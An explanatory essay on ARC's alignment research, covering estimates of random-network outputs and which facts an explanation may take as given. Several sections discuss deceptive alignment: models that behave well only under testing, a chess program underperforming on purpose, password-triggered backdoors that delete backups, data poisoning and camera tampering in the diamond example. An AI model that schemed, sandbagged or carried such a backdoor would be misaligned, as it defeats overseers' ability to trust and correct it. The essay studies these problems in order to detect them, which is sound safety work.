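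### Wide networks with random weights

The best evidence so far comes from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights on Gaussian inputs. They do this by calculating how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer, without running the network.

Their method, cumulant propagation, describes a distribution by a series of numbers called cumulants. The first are the averages, the next are variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. Suppose two neurons each receive a value from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and replace negative values with 0. Each has an average output of about 0.40. If the next layer adds twice the first neuron's output and subtracts the second's, its average is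 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. The full method also carries forward the higher cumulants, up to a chosen order K, and approximates the neurons' response by polynomials. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so the distributions stay close to bell curves and a few orders are enough.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and small enough error tolerances, their method reaches squared error ε² in time that grows as n/ε², where n is the number of neurons per layer. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof covers neurons whose response is a polynomial, but the method also works in practice for the usual kind of neuron.

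In experiments, they varied the width from 4 to 256 and the number of hidden layers from 2 to 12. They measured the true averages by running each network on about 17 billion random inputs. At width 256, their best methods outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers, the methods did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In actual running time, the method is often slower than sampling, which ARC attributes to unoptimized code.

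The method did particularly well on rare events. In one test, it used about as much computing as drawing 5,695 random samples. Its error was under 30 per cent of the true probability even for events so rare that sampling would need about 100 times as many draws to expect one case. With only 5,695 draws, sampling would usually have found no cases and given an estimate of zero.

ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd have opened the problem to the public, and AIcrowd says ARC's methods still break down as networks get deeper. Phase 1, the first round with prizes, used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. The current phase, which closes on 17 October 2026, uses 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The published entries are a poor guide to what works best. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites one contestant's count of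 1,405 graded submissions, of which 864 scored better than the contestant's own, and nearly all of those were undocumented.

### What random networks leave untested

Networks with random weights hold no learned facts, and they need no explanation because ARC's formulation treats the weights as the random question c. These results therefore show that structural analysis can beat sampling when there is only noise. They don't test whether an explanation can include stored facts, or whether anyone can find such an explanation during training.

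This method could also miss stored facts. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for the other 1,023 names. Its average output is about 0.001, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. A bell curve with these values would practically never reach 1, which is 32 standard deviations above the average, so an estimator that kept only the first two orders would lose the fact. ARC expects higher-order departures of some kind to matter in trained networks, and wants the explanation to specify which ones the estimator should track.

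A first attempt at this concerns a two-layer network with a very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer is trained. The explanation is a set of numerical tables summarising the function the network computes. The tables fit within the permitted length, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them in parallel with the network. But in 2025 ARC had only partly worked out how to turn them into an estimate. Wu and colleagues trained a small network by adjusting its weights to reduce a mechanistic estimate of its error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only for random weights.

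ARC has suggested that the explanation of a fully trained network could be a compressed description of its weights, with an estimator treating whatever the description leaves out as random. ARC no longer thinks this works exactly as first stated. For example, a network might begin by scrambling its own weights, and the structure that matters might then be in the scrambled result. ARC has also been unable to derive an adequate accuracy estimate for its trained 432-parameter network.

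The principle goes far beyond what these results establish. Wu and colleagues call it bold and point out that, if it is true, one could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and each program's strategy, without having them play. They support it by arguing that checking inputs blindly should never be better than choosing deliberately what to check. This is plausible for someone who already understands the network well enough to choose, but ARC has yet to show that such an understanding of a trained network can be acquired.

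## Which behaviour may be left unexplained, and what could hide in it?

Nobody can work out from a network's weights how often people write "Obama" after "Barack". An explanation of a model trained on real text therefore has to take as given some facts about the training data, called empirical regularities.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, came to think that deciding which facts qualify might be the central question of ARC's research and the point where the research was most likely to fail. ARC recommends his 2025 essays to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans.

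### An exemption without a clear limit

Matolcsi asks why, if researchers can take "Obama follows Barack" as given, they can't also take "the model behaves well when asked" as given. Leaving that good behaviour unexplained would also mean leaving it unexplained in a model that behaves well only when it is being tested.

Many facts lie between these two examples. Suppose a model has learned and uses two facts, that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never learned that gravity explains both. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them. It may also be much shorter if the model has learned many such facts.

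A scoring rule that rewards this saving would lead the explainer (the program that searches for explanations) to rediscover physics that the model doesn't use. The search could take far more computing than training did, and might run out of time before it reached any behaviour that matters for safety. The opposite mistake is to list the old cases when the model has learned the law and applies it to new ones, because the list won't predict what the model does with the new cases.

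### Capacity allocation

In 2025 ARC hoped to find a formula that scores explanations and gives more credit for explaining important things. It did not plan to separate facts that need explaining from facts that don't. An automatic search would improve the explanation until it had used up its computing budget, a fixed percentage of the computing used for training. The search would find the easiest and most important parts first. Matolcsi calls the problem of using this budget on the right things "capacity allocation".

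For this to work, explaining why "Obama" follows "Barack" must add almost nothing to the score. But suppose the model behaves well in tests because it has the goal of gaining power and has inferred that pretending will help. Splitting "it behaves well" into those two claims must then improve the score, and the search must be able to find the split easily. Matolcsi knew of no plan for a formal language of explanations with these properties, and doubted that one was possible.

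He considered several ways to narrow the task. An explainer could cover only the model's reasoning and take its knowledge of the world as given, but the two probably can't be separated cleanly. The knowledge sometimes needs explaining too. For example, estimating how likely a model is to see a signal to start a coup may require explaining what it has learned about the situations it will face. Much of the model's reasoning may also have causes that the model doesn't know, as is common in human psychology, so the explainer could waste its budget there as well.

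Another idea was to explain only what the model itself understands. Matolcsi worried that this treats the model too much like a person. He could not see what the idea would mean for ARC's small networks, which find the second-largest number in a list.

ARC also considered working backwards from catastrophic actions. A slow but trusted program would label the model's actions, and the explanation would only have to cover why the label is rarely "catastrophic". The search for an explanation could then concentrate on the parts of the model that affect the label. But ARC had no method for tracing the label back to those parts.

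One suggestion was to avoid real data by having a second network generate the inputs from random numbers. The generator, the model and the catastrophe detector would then form one large program, with no outside facts to take as given. Matolcsi replied that the generator must have learned from real data, so explaining it would raise the same problem. An ARC researcher who had hoped to postpone the question eventually agreed that no realistic application could avoid it.

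### Letting training decide

A defender of ARC's plan argued that training already settles which facts a network stores individually and which it covers with a general rule. A network doesn't have enough weights to store separately that apples fall, that pears fall, and so on for every object. Nobody specifies which facts to combine into a rule and which, like "Obama", to store. Training reduces prediction error, and the network ends up with a workable mixture of the two. A good scoring rule for explanations could likewise take as given only what training has made the model store.

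This would deal with the apples and the Moon, because the explanation would have to store the two facts separately or derive them from gravity, whichever the model does. The defender thought it would also expose deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. The explanation could not list such a model's good behaviour as a stored fact, because the behaviour comes from the model's reasoning.

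Matolcsi agreed that training allocates capacity well, and thought of training roughly as a preference for simple models combined with evidence. But training can succeed whether or not the resulting model is scheming. The explainer has to uncover scheming even when doing so neither improves predictions nor simplifies the explanation, while ignoring the many other features that are equally irrelevant to performance. He could not see what preference among explanations would do both.

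Suppose two explanations predict every test result. One lists the model's good behaviour in 1,200 bits, and the other takes 1,500 bits to derive that behaviour from a plan to deceive the testers. A score based only on length and accuracy would favour the list, even if the model is following the plan. The defender answered that the score should reflect how the model arrived at its behaviour, but nobody had a formula that did this.

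### What ARC takes as given in 2026

ARC gave a much bolder answer in 2026. Christiano almost certainly wrote it, since the writer had recently returned to ARC and described the remaining work in nearly the same words as *Returning to ARC*.

ARC says it once expected to treat some logical facts as inexplicable, such as the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. That was worrying, because someone could then treat "the model tells the truth" as inexplicable too. ARC now holds that everything in a purely computational system needs an explanation. The rules of chess and two chess programs form such a system, so an explanation should make it possible to calculate that one program is, say, 96.2 per cent less likely to beat the other after losing its queen.

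In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano applies this to a chess program that decides not to play well in certain games. The explanation would never contain the statement that the program isn't trying. But the estimated chance of winning would be lower in those games, because the explanation has to include whatever makes the program play badly.

"Everything" here means all the structure that a model has learned. Under the matching sampling principle, the explanation can omit unstructured detail, which the estimator handles with computing time. ARC therefore no longer thinks it has to divide a limited explanation among questions about the model, though a very specific question that takes *n* bits to state might need another *n* bits of advice.

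An explanation may take as given only facts about where the inputs come from. For example, an explanation of GPT-2's accuracy on "Barack Obama" can assume the empirical regularity that people write "Obama" after "Barack", but it must derive GPT-2's high score for "Obama" from the model's weights.

ARC allows black-box methods for learning about the world because training has optimized the model's weights to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, but nothing has optimized nature that way. Suppose each input is a number drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown average, and we know from the weights that the network fails whenever the input is above 3. If the true average is 0, the network fails on about 0.135 per cent of inputs. Running it on 100 sampled inputs would usually produce no failures, and estimating the failure rate this way has a typical error of 0.37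 percentage points. Using the same 100 inputs to estimate the average, and then calculating how much of the curve lies above 3, reduces the typical error to about 0.04 points.

### Why "the model behaves well" doesn't qualify

ARC prefers the facts it takes as given to be as simple as possible. The association between "Barack" and "Obama" takes up a tiny part of a model's weights, but ARC considers "the model always behaves well when asked" about as complicated as the model itself. ARC wants a very large collection of simple facts that, together with the weights, would let someone derive how well the model performs.

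Suppose an incomplete explanation of a model predicts that it will misbehave on one input in a million, but a billion test inputs produce no misbehaviour. The model may recognize tests, or the world may never produce the inputs on which this model would misbehave. The second hypothesis would shorten the description of the billion inputs by about 1,440 bits. But stating it requires a description of the model, which takes 16 billion bits for a billion parameters at 16 bits each, so any method that weighs simplicity against evidence would reject it.

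The calculation only works if it counts the bits needed to describe the model. ARC's estimator already has the weights, so a code that could refer to "this model" without counting those bits might state the same hypothesis in a few hundred bits, provided it could define misbehaviour briefly. The saving of 1,440 bits would then justify including the hypothesis, and the explanation would wrongly attribute to the data something the model does. ARC's argument therefore seems to require that facts about the data be stated without referring to the model.

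A version of the capacity allocation problem also remains, because someone has to decide which facts about the world to learn. ARC wants roughly the facts the model has learned, and proposes to learn whatever is needed to predict the model's loss. It expects this to cover at least everything training could have taught the model. An explanation could then list the falling apples and the orbiting Moon without deriving gravity.

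ARC has not tested any of this and has spent very little time on real data, though it now regards the subject as a series of bounded technical questions. It wants to explain networks in purely computational settings first, and expects it could then test its approach to data fairly quickly. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says explaining even the small AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone.

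### Small entries with large consequences

Even if ARC can exclude "the model behaves well", the short entries that remain could still be dangerous, because an entry's size in bits doesn't measure what happens when someone uses it. ARC's reply doesn't discuss this problem, but a variation on the toy network shows how it arises.

Suppose the network has memorized a table that assigns one of 16 actions in an office computer system to each of 1,024 codes. Most of the actions are harmless, such as sending a reminder, but one deletes all the backups. If the actions were assigned at random, each row takes 4 bits to record and the whole table takes 4,096 bits. Changing a row from "delete the backups" to "send a reminder" makes the system safer but leaves the table the same size.

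Prediction error is also a poor guide to what matters. Suppose an ordinary code comes up once in 1,000 requests and a deletion code once in 10 million. Leaving a row out of the explanation adds 4 bits of surprise each time the row is used, which averages 0.004 bits per request for the ordinary code and 0.0000004 for the deletion code. A method that ranks facts by how much they improve prediction would score the ordinary row 10,000 times as high as the deletion row. But if a wrong reminder costs $1 and a wrong deletion costs $100 million, an error in the deletion row has an expected cost per request 10,000 times that of an error in the ordinary row.

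A simple backdoor, in which a secret password triggers an action, can take little more space than ten rows of the table. A password of eight random letters carries about 38 bits, and the action adds 4. Someone who tried a million random passwords would have about one chance in 209,000 of finding the right one. Mark Xu says ARC's paper on backdoors was motivated partly by an analogy between backdoors and deceptive alignment.

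The trigger also weakens the protection that ARC's complexity argument seems to offer. A full description of good behaviour may take billions of bits, but only about 42 bits may separate a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well unless someone types the password.

ARC could answer that the network's response to the password follows from its weights, so an explanation may not take it as given. An explainer that follows training should record the new behaviour when the network learns it. ARC's rule against extrapolating also helps. If an estimator has read 1,000 harmless rows and assumes that the other 24 are random, it will estimate that one or two of them delete the backups, whereas ordinary sampling would suggest that none do. But the estimator would give the same estimate for a safe table until someone read the remaining rows or showed that training had made them safe.

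The estimate of how often people will type the password is weaker, because it has to come from data. If the password appears three times per billion requests on average, a sample of a billion requests still has a 5 per cent chance of not containing it. At 10 billion requests a year, that rate would cause about 30 deletions. Past requests are also a poor guide to future use if someone learns the password tomorrow.

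ARC acknowledges that data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples in the training data, is an exception to its assumption that nature isn't trying to fool us. A planted trigger falls under this exception, so the assumption can't be relied on there. In the bell-curve example, someone could plant an input of 50 even though the fitted curve gives it almost no chance of appearing.

Unlike a planted fact, scheming that comes from a model's general reasoning needn't correspond to any small entry in the data. ARC's requirement to explain all computation applies directly to such a model, so its 2026 answer is stronger against this kind of scheming than against a planted fact, though in both cases ARC first has to find the explanation.

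### Reading the entries, or doing without them

Reading the whole table would find the deletion row, however rarely it was used. This is easy for 1,024 rows, but it works only if the reader can tell from a row alone that it is dangerous. Suppose one entry identifies a user as an administrator, and another part of the network carries out administrators' commands without asking for confirmation. Neither refers to deletion, yet together they let that user delete the backups. In a model that held 900 million facts, there would be about 4 × 10^17 pairs to check, and harm might depend on three or more entries.

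A proof that holds for any entries could avoid this work by showing that the output stage never produces a deletion command. But the office system may sometimes have to delete old backups. Whether a deletion is proper or disastrous then depends on the entries, so someone has to examine the ones that lead to deletion. In a random table, that would be about 64 of the 1,024 rows.

A dangerous entry might also be easier to recognize when someone uses it. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a method that would explain why a model normally produces a certain result, then flag cases where the same result has a different cause. ARC expected it to be "radically easier" to recognize a backdoor from the input that triggers it than to find one in a model that nobody is using.

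This may not work for a stored table, because every row produces its answer through the same lookup. If the network normally deletes backups because of a legitimate row, a deletion caused by a planted row has the same immediate cause, a lookup. The method would have to find some other difference, such as how the row got into the table. ARC has made this work a lower priority, and nobody has yet turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture.

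### Behaviour that depends on outside tools

Many models now run code, search the web and talk to people, so their success depends on things that nobody can derive from their weights. In 2025 ARC said that an explanation should include whatever the model has learned about these things. Matolcsi objected that this might explain why the model expects to succeed, when the aim was to explain why it actually succeeds.

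In 2026, ARC answered that it wants to explain actual success. The explanation would include facts about the environment, such as "typing an expression into the calculator gives an accurate result". ARC would learn these facts much as a model learns from data, by predicting quantities that matter along the way.

A calculator is an easier case because it is a program, so an analyst could replace the learned fact with an explanation of how the calculator works. Search results are harder because people write some web pages to mislead, and a model might even publish a page that it later reads. ARC's reason for trusting samples of nature doesn't apply to these pages.

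Other people and AI systems are harder still. Matolcsi points out that we expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves, even if we don't know where they buy it. Often the only concise explanation is that people are pursuing goals. ARC calls an explanation of a model's behaviour "teleological" if it relies on what training made the model do, and "mechanistic" if it relies on how the weights produce the behaviour.

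Explanations that rely on goals can hide the behaviour that matters. ARC's standard example is an AI that guards a diamond while its owners watch through cameras. "The AI is competent and wants the cameras to show the diamond" explains the pictures equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. A mechanistic explanation would trace the pictures to light reflected from an object that stays in place, and it would no longer apply if a thief replaced the diamond with a fake.

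The claim "the assistant our model hired does what we ask" has the same problem. It is short, but by ARC's standard it isn't a simple fact, because the assistant may be as complicated as the model. If the assistant is another AI whose weights are available, an analyst can try to explain it too. ARC doesn't promise this will work, and accepts that an aligned model may be unsure whether an AI it builds is aligned. If another company runs the assistant and keeps the weights secret, the analyst has only a record of its past behaviour.
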